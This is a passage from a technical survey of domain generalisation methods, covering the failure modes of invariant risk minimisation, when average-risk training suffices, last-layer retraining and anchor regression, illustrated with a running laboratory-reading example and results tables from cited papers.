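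Linear IRM relies on colour more than average-risk training does, and it has a higher test loss. It passes the scaling test because two errors cancel. When shape and colour agree, it predicts 0.96, slightly more than the true average label of 0.95 in the first domain and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it predicts 0.29 in the direction of the shape, which is less than the true averages of 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling its predictions down would reduce the first error and increase the second. The exact constraint applies to the two cases separately, which rules out this predictor.

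Tuning $\lambda$ would not help much, because the weight on colour rises steadily as $\lambda$ goes from zero to infinity. More domains of the same kind would not help much either. The test is linear in $b_e$, so any two domains give the same solutions as all of them, and linear IRM selects the same predictor for any number of training domains with $\beta_e$ below 0.28. With the exact constraint, by contrast, two domains are enough here to find every invariant predictor. The number of domains IRM needs therefore depends on how the domains differ and on which classifiers it allows.

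The damage is limited in two ways. Every predictor in the table except the constant one assigns the label that the shape indicates, so these predictors are all right 90% of the time in every domain and differ only in their confidence. And the extra solution exists only if shape is more than about 85% reliable (or less than 15%). In the original Colored MNIST, shape is 75% reliable, which may be why the original experiment did not reveal the problem. In the paper's experiment with neural networks on a version with 90% reliability, IRMv1 and average-risk training had about the same test loss. IRMv1 had lost its advantage but did not do worse than average-risk training, although the theory had predicted that it would.

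Even when the training domains are enough to identify the invariant predictors, exact IRM can choose the wrong one, because it selects for low training loss rather than low worst-case risk. In another example from the paper, two features each predict the label in the same way in every domain, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. The second feature takes the value 0, which carries no information, more often in some domains than in others. If it is rarely 0 in the training domains, IRM selects it because its training loss is slightly lower. In a domain where it is almost always 0, the resulting predictor has a loss of 0.50, no better than always predicting zero, while a predictor using the first feature would still have a loss of 0.47.

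### Sampling noise

The exact constraint requires equalities that a finite sample almost never satisfies. In the running example, the covariance of exposure and illness is 1 in both laboratories. Suppose it comes out as 0.98 in the noisier laboratory's sample, a normal error with 10,000 patients, and every other estimate is exact. The causal predictor then fails the test, because its best multiplier is 1 in one laboratory and 0.98 in the other. The only remaining solutions are the zero predictor, with a risk of 3, and a predictor with weights of $-0.08$ on exposure and $0.03$ on the reading, with a risk of 2.995. If the covariance comes out as 1.02 instead, there is still a reasonable solution, with weights of 1.05 on exposure and 0.09 on the reading.

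More domains make this worse, because each adds an equation but no unknowns. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with three two-bit domains in which shape is 75% reliable. With the exact probabilities, linear IRM finds the predictor that uses only shape. Changing each probability by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling noise makes it return the zero predictor instead.

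IRMv1 tolerates small violations because it uses a penalty. In the same example, its solutions with and without noise are similar for small $\lambda$, but at some larger value the solution with noise suddenly drops to zero. A larger $\lambda$ therefore brings IRMv1 closer to the invariant predictor only if the sample is large enough. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, saw a related effect across a range of invariance penalties. As they strengthened the penalties, the models began to lose stable features at a lower penalty strength with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192.

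### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can make the penalty disappear without becoming invariant. For squared error, the test $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ holds whenever $f$ equals the label on every training example, whichever features the network uses. With cross-entropy, the penalty approaches zero as the network becomes more confident in the correct training labels. Group DRO had the same weakness on CelebA.

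Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that this is not just a fault of particular penalties. In their model, an example's features are the label times a stable direction, plus the label times $\theta$ times a spurious direction, plus noise. The number $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and differs between domains. There are two training domains and many more dimensions than examples. Here, a linear classifier *interpolates* if it classifies every training example correctly by at least some minimum margin.

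For suitable signal strengths and numbers of dimensions, any learning rule that interpolates has, with at least 99% probability, an error of at least 50% in the worst domain. In this model, a classifier that uses only the stable direction also interpolates and is accurate in every domain, but no learning rule can reliably distinguish it from the other interpolating classifiers.

In high dimensions, the noise in each example is almost unrelated to the noise in the others. To classify an example correctly by a margin, the classifier has to add some of that example to its weights, and adding many examples from a domain with $\theta = 1$ also adds the spurious direction. The result is strongest when one domain is much smaller than the other. When the domains are of equal size, the proof requires that the spurious signal be sufficiently stronger than the stable one and that $\theta$ in the second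 domain not be too negative.

Wald and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 800 examples from a domain with $\theta = 1$ and 100 from one with $\theta = 0$. In low dimensions, IRMv1, Group DRO and three other methods had clearly lower worst-case error than average-risk training. Above about 100 dimensions, the classifiers began to fit all the training data and the advantage shrank. In the highest dimensions, IRMv1 was practically identical to average-risk training.

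Their remedy is to impose invariance on data that the model has not memorised. They split each domain's data in two and train a separate classifier for each domain on the first halves. On the second halves, they learn only $v_1$ and $v_2$, the weights for combining the two classifiers. For example, if $\theta$ is 1 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second, subtracting half of the first classifier from the second cancels the spurious direction and keeps half of the stable one. They learn the weights under the constraint that positive examples have the same average score in both domains.

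Wald and colleagues prove that this works in their model if the domains differ in $\theta$, the signals are strong enough and there are enough held-out examples. They also tried a similar method on Waterbirds, using a fairness penalty on the difference in missed waterbirds between land and water backgrounds. When they added the penalty to ordinary training, it stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and fitted all the training data. When they used it in the second stage of the two-stage method, it reduced the difference by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. This second stage reused the training data, so the benefit there seems to come from learning only two numbers.

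### If the stable features determine the label

IRM can fail even without noise or large networks if the stable features fully determine the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that stable features usually do fully determine the label when people label pictures, because people look at the object and ignore the background.

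In one example, the stable feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and equals the label. A spurious feature $x_2$ equals $x_1$ most of the time, but how often depends on the domain. The rule "predict 1 if $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ is above 0.75" is right on every training example. It therefore satisfies the IRM constraint for a loss that counts only right and wrong answers, and adding more such training domains would never rule it out. But if $x_2$ equals 10 in a new domain, the rule always predicts 1, even when the label is 0.

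To rule out such predictors, Ahuja and colleagues add an *information bottleneck*, which favours the representation that keeps the least information about the input while still predicting the label well. In the example, keeping $x_2$ adds information without improving the predictions, so the bottleneck removes it. In practice, they add the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 objective as a second penalty.

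Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee for this case assumes that a gap separates the two classes in the stable features, that these features are bounded, and that every value they take in future domains already appears in training. The spurious features must also be a linear function of the stable ones plus noise. Without the assumption about future values, many boundaries separate the training classes equally well, and they prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible worst-case error. Linear regression does not have this problem, since a slope learned on one range of inputs also determines the predictions outside it.

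The bottleneck can also discard the wrong features. Suppose that the label depends on whether two stable bits are equal, with some noise, and that a single spurious bit predicts it better in training. The spurious bit contains less information than the pair, so the bottleneck alone prefers it, and only the invariance constraint rules it out. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend using both. The table gives their error rates on two small simulated tasks, where 0.50 is guessing:

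| Task | Training domains | Average-risk training | IRM | Bottleneck alone | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable features determine the label | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable features determine the label | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Stable features leave some uncertainty | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Stable features leave some uncertainty | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

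On the first task, the bottleneck alone solves the problem, but the combined method fails when there are six domains. On the second, IRM helps once there are enough domains, and adding the bottleneck makes it slightly worse. Of the four methods, only the combined one has a theoretical guarantee in both situations, but it was not a safe default in these experiments. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help in a similar case on photographs. But tuning for an unseen domain is hard, and the combined method has two penalty weights to set instead of one.

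### Later work on the repairs

Each repair relies on assumptions about future domains that the training data cannot confirm. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for domain generalisation as a whole. In its framework, the ideal predictor is optimal in every possible domain, so it must at least be optimal in every training domain. Its representation must also preserve the information in the stable features. Neither condition is enough to guarantee success. Methods in the IRM family add the condition that the training domains cover every combination of stable and spurious features.

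With only a few training domains, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee success. Vuong and colleagues argue that most methods pursue these conditions while neglecting the necessary ones, and can end up with a worse solution than average-risk training because they discard stable information. They find that combining several models helps to preserve this information, and propose a method that aligns domains only within parts of the representation. Their analysis assumes unlimited data in each domain, so it does not address sampling noise or memorisation.

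Wang and colleagues study how a model's use of a spurious feature changes as a penalty gets stronger. Using a method from the physics of phase transitions, they expand each objective around the point where the model does not use the feature. Some penalties change whether the model picks up the feature at all, so they can remove it completely at a finite strength. The IRM penalty mainly shrinks the model's use of a feature it has already learned, so some use remains, just as the weight on the laboratory reading never quite reached zero. The expansion also predicts that strengthening the IRM penalty may not reduce the use of the feature steadily, and that very strong penalties can cause sudden drops. Wang and colleagues observed this irregular behaviour in simulations of a simple model and of small neural networks.

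They also tested a penalty built with advance knowledge of how sensitive each feature was to the domain. It suppressed the spurious feature and kept the stable one at every strength they tried. In a harder case, two features each changed between domains but their combination was stable. A penalty based only on each feature's own sensitivity destroyed the useful combination, while one that also accounted for how the features varied together preserved it. None of the standard methods consistently kept the combination while removing the spurious feature. A better penalty therefore solves only part of the problem, because building it requires knowing which features and combinations are sensitive to the domain. Wang and colleagues point out that associations in a finite number of training domains cannot identify these without further assumptions about the structure of the data or its causes.

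## Under which shifts is average-risk training enough?

Average-risk training needs no penalty or domain labels, and it sometimes finds the same predictor as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) would. Whether it does depends on which part of the data-generating process changes between domains.

### What changes between domains

Suppose all the laboratories in the running example are equally precise but serve towns with different levels of exposure to the toxin, so the variance of $X_1$ differs between towns. The best weights do not depend on this variance, so average-risk training finds them, and no linear predictor does better in any town. Although the reading is an effect of the illness, dropping it would only reduce accuracy.

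In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the expected label given all the inputs stays the same. Average-risk training handles this well only if the model class contains the true rule. Suppose the rule is $Y = X^2$ everywhere and we fit a straight line. The best line is $x - 1/6$ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but $3x - 13/6$ for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. At $x = 2$, the first line predicts 1.83 instead of 4.

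If the laboratories differ in precision, the expected severity given exposure and reading also differs between them. Average-risk training then keeps a weight of $2/(2+\bar v)$ on the reading, however many patients are in the training data. The same kind of bias arises if a hidden variable affects both the label and an input, and the strength of this link varies between domains.

| What changes | Toxin example | Average-risk training with unlimited data | IRM with unlimited data and enough domains |
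|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs | Exposure differs between towns | Best predictor in every domain, if the model class contains it | The same predictor |
| How an effect of the label responds to it | Laboratories differ in precision | Still relies on the effect | Drops the effect, under the conditions given earlier |
| How a hidden variable links an input to the label | Unrecorded age affects the illness and a second reading, by different amounts | Still relies on the link | Drops the linked input, under similar conditions |
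| How the label responds to its causes | A new treatment blocks the toxin | No guarantee | No guarantee |

### How much data each method needs

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the two methods when data are limited. They assume that some representation of the input gives the same expected label, with the same variance, in every domain. They also assume that in at least one possible domain the rest of the input adds no information about the label, as with the broken laboratory. Their version of IRM minimises the average risk among predictors whose gradient penalty is at most $\epsilon$.

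The bounds apply to a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors. Let $L$ be a limit on the loss and $L'$ a limit on its derivative with respect to the multiplier $w$. Under covariate shift, the following numbers of examples are enough for each method to come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$n_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{IRM}} = \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\; \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

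The second term for IRM does not depend on the number of candidates, so the two requirements are nearly equal when the set of candidates is large. With a million candidates, $L = L' = 1$, $\nu = \epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the requirements are about 14,000 and 14,600 examples. The comparison is rough because these sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary.

If the label causes an input or shares a hidden cause with it, average-risk training needs no more data to converge, but it converges to the wrong predictor. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the invariant weights after $(16L'^4/\epsilon^2)\log(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$ examples. This result requires the candidate predictors to include the invariant one and exclude any close to zero, and the training domains to differ enough. The number of domains needed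 grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$, or as $n^p$ if the rule is a polynomial of degree $p$. A cubic rule with ten inputs would need on the order of 1,000 domains, which few datasets have.

They tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST, always with a strong link between colour and label in training that reverses in the test domain. In the first version the labels have no noise, and the link comes only from which images the researchers selected. The second is the original task, in which the label sets the colour. In the third, colour depends on whether noise flipped the label, and the fourth mixes the last two mechanisms. Each cell gives the test error of average-risk training, then of IRM, in per cent:

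| Source of the colour link | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of images | 47.3 / 42.8 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |
| Label | 78.0 / 77.1 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 72.0 / 32.8 |
| Label noise | 65.2 / 65.6 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 67.6 / 44.9 |
| Both | 65.4 / 67.0 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

In the first version, a covariate shift, both methods overcame the colour link with enough data, and neither was clearly better. In the others, more data barely helped average-risk training but improved IRM a lot. However, IRM had no clear advantage at 1,000 images, and in the third version it ended up only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight using data from the training domains alone, but they only considered values between 10,000 and 100,000. This range excluded weak penalties, which training-domain accuracy would probably have favoured.

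The bias can also be too small to matter. In a regression with ten inputs and a hidden common cause, the squared distance from the true weights with 50 examples was 1.48 for average-risk training and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.07 for both.

Ahuja and colleagues suspect that many image datasets are close to the covariate-shift case, because people label pictures in much the same way everywhere. This could explain why IRM often fails to beat average-risk training on them. They also point out that IRM can do little to help if the domains don't overlap in the stable features, as may happen with photographs and sketches of birds.

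### If one rule is always right

The first version of Colored MNIST is a covariate shift only because shape determines the label exactly. Suppose instead that an image's shape indicates label 1 with 90% certainty, while its colour points to 0. With the same selection of images, the probability that the label is 1 would be 0.50 in the first training domain and 0.99 in the test domain. Even modest uncertainty about the label can therefore make a harmless shift harmful.

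If a rule is right on every example in every domain, no other rule has a lower average risk or a lower worst-case risk. The rule also satisfies the IRM constraint, so fitting all the training data is consistent with all three objectives. Fitting the training data is enough for good performance if every rule that fits it also agrees with the right one on future inputs. For example, the rule "green means cow" doesn't fit training data that includes a few pictures of cows on sand.

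If every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule also classifies every training image correctly. It satisfies the IRM constraint as well, so shape has no advantage over background under any of the three objectives. Which rule the network uses depends on which it learns more easily. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this with images that placed an easy digit (0 or 1) above a harder picture, such as a car or a truck. The lower picture always determined the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, but when the digit was wrong in 1% of training images, the network learned to recognise the lower picture well.

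Label noise removes the perfect rule, and Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse what this does to a linear classifier with more inputs than training examples. Such a classifier can memorise any example that its main rule gets wrong. Suppose that the stable features predict the original labels perfectly, a shortcut matches a share $\gamma$ of them, and noise then flips a share $\eta$ of the labels. The table shows how many of 1,000 examples each rule leaves to memorise on average when $\gamma = 0.99$:

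| Share of labels flipped | Stable rule | Shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |

In general the difference is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights, and memorising an example makes the weights larger. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the classifier based on the shortcut has the smaller weights if

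$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side measures how much larger the weights on the stable features have to be than those on the shortcut, and $C$ is the average amount that memorising one example adds to the size of the weights. Noise lowers the right side, which favours the shortcut. More data raises the right side, as long as the shortcut is sometimes wrong. If the shortcut is always right in training, the right side is zero, and training favours the shortcut whenever it needs smaller weights, however much data there is.

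A strong IRM penalty makes memorising harder. In Qiao and Low's calculation for a single example, the gradient reverses soon after the prediction starts to lean towards the recorded label. On Colored MNIST, average-risk training was competitive when there was almost no label noise, but IRM did much better as the noise increased. Group DRO clearly outperformed average-risk training at first, but with longer training it also memorised the noisy labels.

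This advantage did not carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and used each dataset's four groups as domains. In Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% for average-risk training and from 87.0% to 58.8% for IRM. In CelebA, it fell from 88.1% to 63.1% for average-risk training and from 88.0% to 59.3% for IRM. Qiao and Low suggest that networks pretrained on other images need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise. The shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the stable feature. In CelebA, for instance, gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair.

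### Diverse training domains

Pooling can cancel a spurious relation if its direction changes between the training domains. Suppose that some laboratories report the reading with its sign reversed, so that $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 2)$, while the others use $X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 2)$. A linear predictor cannot tell which kind of laboratory a patient's reading comes from. Pooled training then gives these results:

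| Share of reversed laboratories in training | Weight on reading | Risk, ordinary laboratory | Risk, reversed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.08 | 4.44 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 1.35 | 3.12 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With equal numbers of ordinary and reversed laboratories, average-risk training finds the causal predictor without any penalty. Even a small share of reversed laboratories removes much of the danger while only slightly worsening performance in the ordinary ones. A more flexible model might not benefit, though. If another input reveals the laboratory, the model can learn the correct sign for each training laboratory but will have no basis for choosing the sign in a new one.

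In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) argue that large differences between training domains explain why average-risk training sometimes beats methods designed for new domains. They prove that pooled least squares gives an invariant predictor if the causal relation between inputs and label is linear and neither the domain nor any hidden variable affects it. The inputs must also exclude unstable effects of the label. Without this condition, the running example would be a counterexample, since exposure affects illness the same way everywhere but pooled regression still uses the reading.

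Their regression example has the same structure as the running one. They point out that the weight on the spurious feature approaches zero as the noise in that feature grows, and attribute this to larger shifts. But in this example the pooled weight depends only on the mean noise, not on how much the noise varies between laboratories. Two laboratories with $v = 1$ and $v = 19$ give a weight of 1/6, and so do two with $v = 10$ each.

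Zheng and Teng also state two theorems that bound the share of domains in which a predictor is far from the right rule. The bounds get tighter as the permitted difference between domains grows. As stated, the theorems are too strong to be right. They cover every predictor and set a maximum but no minimum on how much the domains differ. The same bounds would therefore apply to a predictor that ignores its input, even if a thousand training domains were almost identical.

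Their experiment on Colored MNIST is more informative. The colour was wrong for 10% of images in the first training domain, and they raised the share in the second from 20% to 50%. The accuracy of average-risk training rose from 28.3% to 49.5% in the test domain and fell from 83.6% to 76.3% in the first training domain. Greater diversity removed much of the harm, but test accuracy was still no better than guessing, whereas a greyscale network reached 64.5%. Raising the share to 65% gave an accuracy of about 56%. Colour would cancel completely only if it were wrong for 90% of images in the second domain. The accuracy of IRM also rose, from 15.2% to 57.4%.

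Diversity may also help if each training domain has its own shortcut. A network that relies on shortcuts would then have to learn all of them to fit the data, which may be harder than learning the one stable rule. Qiao and Low suggest this as a reason adding domains could help average-risk training, but they did not test it.

### Mixtures of familiar domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, prove that average-risk training is optimal in a different sense. They study a game with many rounds. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, an opponent picks a domain, and the learner then sees the predictor's risk in that domain and can adjust. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor for the whole sequence, which differs from the per-domain regret used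 in minimax regret training.

For interpolation, the opponent may choose any mixture of a given set of domains. If every domain's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, average-risk training on all domains seen so far has regret that grows at most in proportion to $\log T$ after $T$ rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. No method can guarantee slower growth in total regret, apart from constant factors.

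For extrapolation, the opponent may give some domains slightly negative weights, as long as all the weights sum to 1. Subtracting one convex loss from another can create a loss with several local minima, which makes the problem much harder. If the opponent responds to each choice, no deterministic method can guarantee that regret per round keeps shrinking. If the opponent must fix the sequence in advance, the best possible guarantee is that total regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Average-risk training with a random term added to the total loss achieves this, but finding its solution is computationally intractable in general.

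These results suit a hospital network that keeps receiving labelled data and can retrain. They don't guarantee a low risk in the next domain, since the best fixed predictor may do badly there. They also don't cover a laboratory with noise $v = 20$ if all the earlier ones had noise between 1 and 3, because no mixture of the earlier laboratories matches it.

### Retraining only the last layer

In the running example, the average-risk predictor already has the right inputs, and only the number $b$ is wrong. A hundred labelled patients from a laboratory with $v = 20$ would typically be enough to move $b$ from 0.5 to about 0.09, which lowers the risk from 5.50 to about 1.8. A large network may be similar if its earlier layers compute both stable and spurious features but its last layer, a linear classifier, weights them badly.

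Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested this on image datasets whose domains are sources or styles, such as photographs and sketches. They used average-risk training to fit a network to the training domains, froze its features, and retrained the last layer on data that included the test domain. They call this "cheating" because a new domain's labels are normally unavailable, though they measured accuracy on separate examples.

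Accuracy was about 10–15% higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to the accuracy of a network trained from start to finish with access to the test domain, but about five points lower in a few domains. The same procedure did not work well on features from before the network had trained on these tasks, so the gain was not just due to having many features to choose from.

They then compared ways of training the last layer without the test domain. Their own method, DARE, rescales each domain's features to have the same mean and covariance before fitting one classifier to all of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the domains of each dataset:

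| Dataset | Pooled training | Equal weight per domain | IRM | Group DRO | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 42.4 |

IRM beat pooled training on three of the four datasets, but giving each domain equal weight did about as well as IRM. None of the methods helped nearly as much as labelled data from the test domain. Good features therefore aren't enough by themselves, because the training domains may not show how to weight them.

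Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results for shortcuts. They trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land scored 38.4% in the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94.0% on the grey ones. It could recognise the birds but relied on the background when there was one. This network had been pretrained on a large set of other photographs, from which it may have learned much about birds.

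They corrected the last layer by replacing it with one trained on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion.

| Dataset | Average-risk training | Same network, last layer retrained | Group DRO |
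|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

Kirichenko and colleagues roughly matched Group DRO by retraining only one layer, with a similar loss of average accuracy. Their method still needs group labels, but only for the small held-out set. Retraining on examples the network had already seen worked less well. The method also cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. When a digit perfectly predicted the label in the experiment with two-part images, the network still learned enough to recognise a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not enough to tell cars from trucks reliably.

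Kirichenko and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2023) later removed the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that features from average-risk training were highly competitive with those from Group DRO. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies a rescaling similar to DARE's for linear classifiers on frozen features.

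The last layer's inputs may not be the best features to reuse, though. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that features from earlier layers are often far more useful in new domains. Without any data from the new domain, classifiers on these features often did about as well as last-layer retraining did with such data. One likely reason is that training tends to pull examples of a class together in the final layer, which discards differences that may matter in a new domain.

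## Can one choose how strong a shift to guard against?

If the drift in laboratory readings is limited, the best predictor lies between the average-risk one and the causal one. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) proposed a method in which a single parameter, $\gamma$, sets how much drift to allow for.

### How anchor regression works

An *anchor* is a variable that makes the data vary but that nothing else in the system influences. Here it is the domain. Let $\mu_e(f)$ be the mean error $Y - f(X)$ of a linear predictor $f$ in domain $e$, and $\sigma_e^2(f)$ the variance of the error there. Under squared error, the risk in the domain is $\mu_e^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Anchor regression multiplies the first part by $\gamma$:

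$$\min_f \; \sum_e w_e\left(\sigma_e^2(f) + \gamma\, \mu_e^2(f)\right)$$

Here $w_e$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $e$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data, while $\gamma = 0$ ignores differences between the domains' means. As $\gamma$ grows, the mean errors in all domains shrink towards zero, if some predictor can make them all zero. The limit is the solution of *instrumental-variable* regression, which economists use to estimate a causal effect from a variable that moves the input and affects the label only through the input.

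The computation is easy. After centring the data, we multiply each domain's mean by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, leave the differences within each domain unchanged, and run least squares on the result. With $\gamma = 5$, the domain means are about 2.24 times as far apart.

For an example, let both laboratories in the running example be equally precise, but let one read a unit too high and the other a unit too low:

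$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, 2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \delta + \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad \delta = \pm 1$$

The predictor with weights $(1-b,\, b)$ has a mean error of $-b\delta$ and an error variance of $2(1-b)^2 + b^2$. With equal numbers of patients from each laboratory, anchor regression minimises $2(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2$, which gives

$$b = \frac{2}{3+\gamma}$$

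The table shows the risk of three such predictors as the shift grows:

| Squared shift $\delta^2$ | $\gamma = 1$ ($b = 0.5$) | $\gamma = 5$ ($b = 0.25$) | $\gamma \to \infty$ ($b = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 7.00 | 2.75 | 2.00 |

Setting $\gamma$ to 5 raises the risk by 0.25 in the familiar laboratories and lowers it by 0.50 at a squared shift of 5. The causal predictor has a lower risk than this one only when the squared shift exceeds $2\gamma + 3$, which is 13 here.

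Reweighting the laboratories could not achieve this. Both have the same risk at $b = 0.5$, so worst-case training returns the least-squares predictor, and no other weighting brings $b$ below 0.5.

### The guarantee

The risk in the example at a squared shift of $\delta^2$ is $2(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \delta^2 b^2$. This rises with $\delta^2$, so if $\delta^2$ is at most $\gamma$, the risk is highest at $\delta^2 = \gamma$. Anchor regression minimises exactly this worst-case risk.

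Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for any linear structural equation model in which each domain adds constants to the equations and leaves the noise alone. Let $v_e$ be the list of constants that training domain $e$ adds, with an average of zero over the domains, and let $v$ be the list for a new domain. Then, for every linear predictor,

$$\sum_e w_e\left(\sigma_e^2(f) + \gamma\, \mu_e^2(f)\right) = \max_{v \in C_\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\left[(Y - f(X))^2\right], \qquad C_\gamma = \Big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma \sum_e w_e v_e v_e^\top\Big\}$$

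The symbol $\preceq$ means that, in every direction, the squared size of the new shift is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared size in training. Anchor regression therefore minimises the worst-case risk over shifts of bounded strength in directions in which the training domains shifted. The weight $\lambda$ in IRMv1 also moves a predictor away from least squares, but it does not correspond to a shift size in this way.

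The theorem also covers domains that shift the label or a hidden variable. Suppose the laboratories agree but a different strain of the illness adds 1 to its severity in one region and subtracts 1 in the other. Anchor regression then gives the reading a weight of $(2+\gamma)/(3+\gamma)$, which rises from 0.75 at $\gamma = 1$ to 0.875 at $\gamma = 5$ and approaches 1. At a squared shift of 25, the predictor for $\gamma = 5$ has a risk of 1.19, and the causal predictor has a risk of 27. A larger $\gamma$ favours the inputs that still predict well under the shifts in the training data. Here, as with the new treatment earlier, that input is the reading, so a larger $\gamma$ does not always bring the predictor closer to the causal one.

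### Choosing the strength

In theory, $\gamma$ should be the ratio of the largest squared shift we expect to the average squared shift in training. If we don't know what shifts to expect, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that holds out whole domains. They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting rentals from the weather and treating each day as a domain. A $\gamma$ of about 2 minimised the 90th percentile of error across days, reducing it by about 10% compared with least squares. For the easiest days, the best $\gamma$ was below 1.

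*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, using records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead in a database not used in training. The paper tests both linear anchor regression and a version built from decision trees.

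With a suitable $\gamma$, the tree version reduced the mean squared error by around 1% on four of the databases and around 3% on data from a Chinese children's hospital, whose patients differed most from those in training. The linear version reduced it by 1–3% on three databases. These gains look small, so the researchers also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. On several databases, anchor regression roughly doubled this number. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the improved model, so it was of little use there.

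Choosing $\gamma$ was difficult. Cross-validation over the training databases typically picked a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the most unusual hospitals. The differences among the training hospitals don't show how different the next one will be. In the linear models, making the ordinary penalty on large weights ten times stronger also lowered the best $\gamma$ about tenfold, so we can't set $\gamma$ from the expected size of the shift alone.

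### Shifts in variance

In the earlier version of the running example, the laboratories have noise $v = 1$ and $v = 3$ but no difference in their means. The mean error is zero in both, so anchor regression gives $b = 0.5$ for every $\gamma$. *Causality-oriented robustness* proposes a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) that also uses differences in variance. It minimises

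$$R^0(f) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\left(R^e(f) - R^0(f)\right)$$

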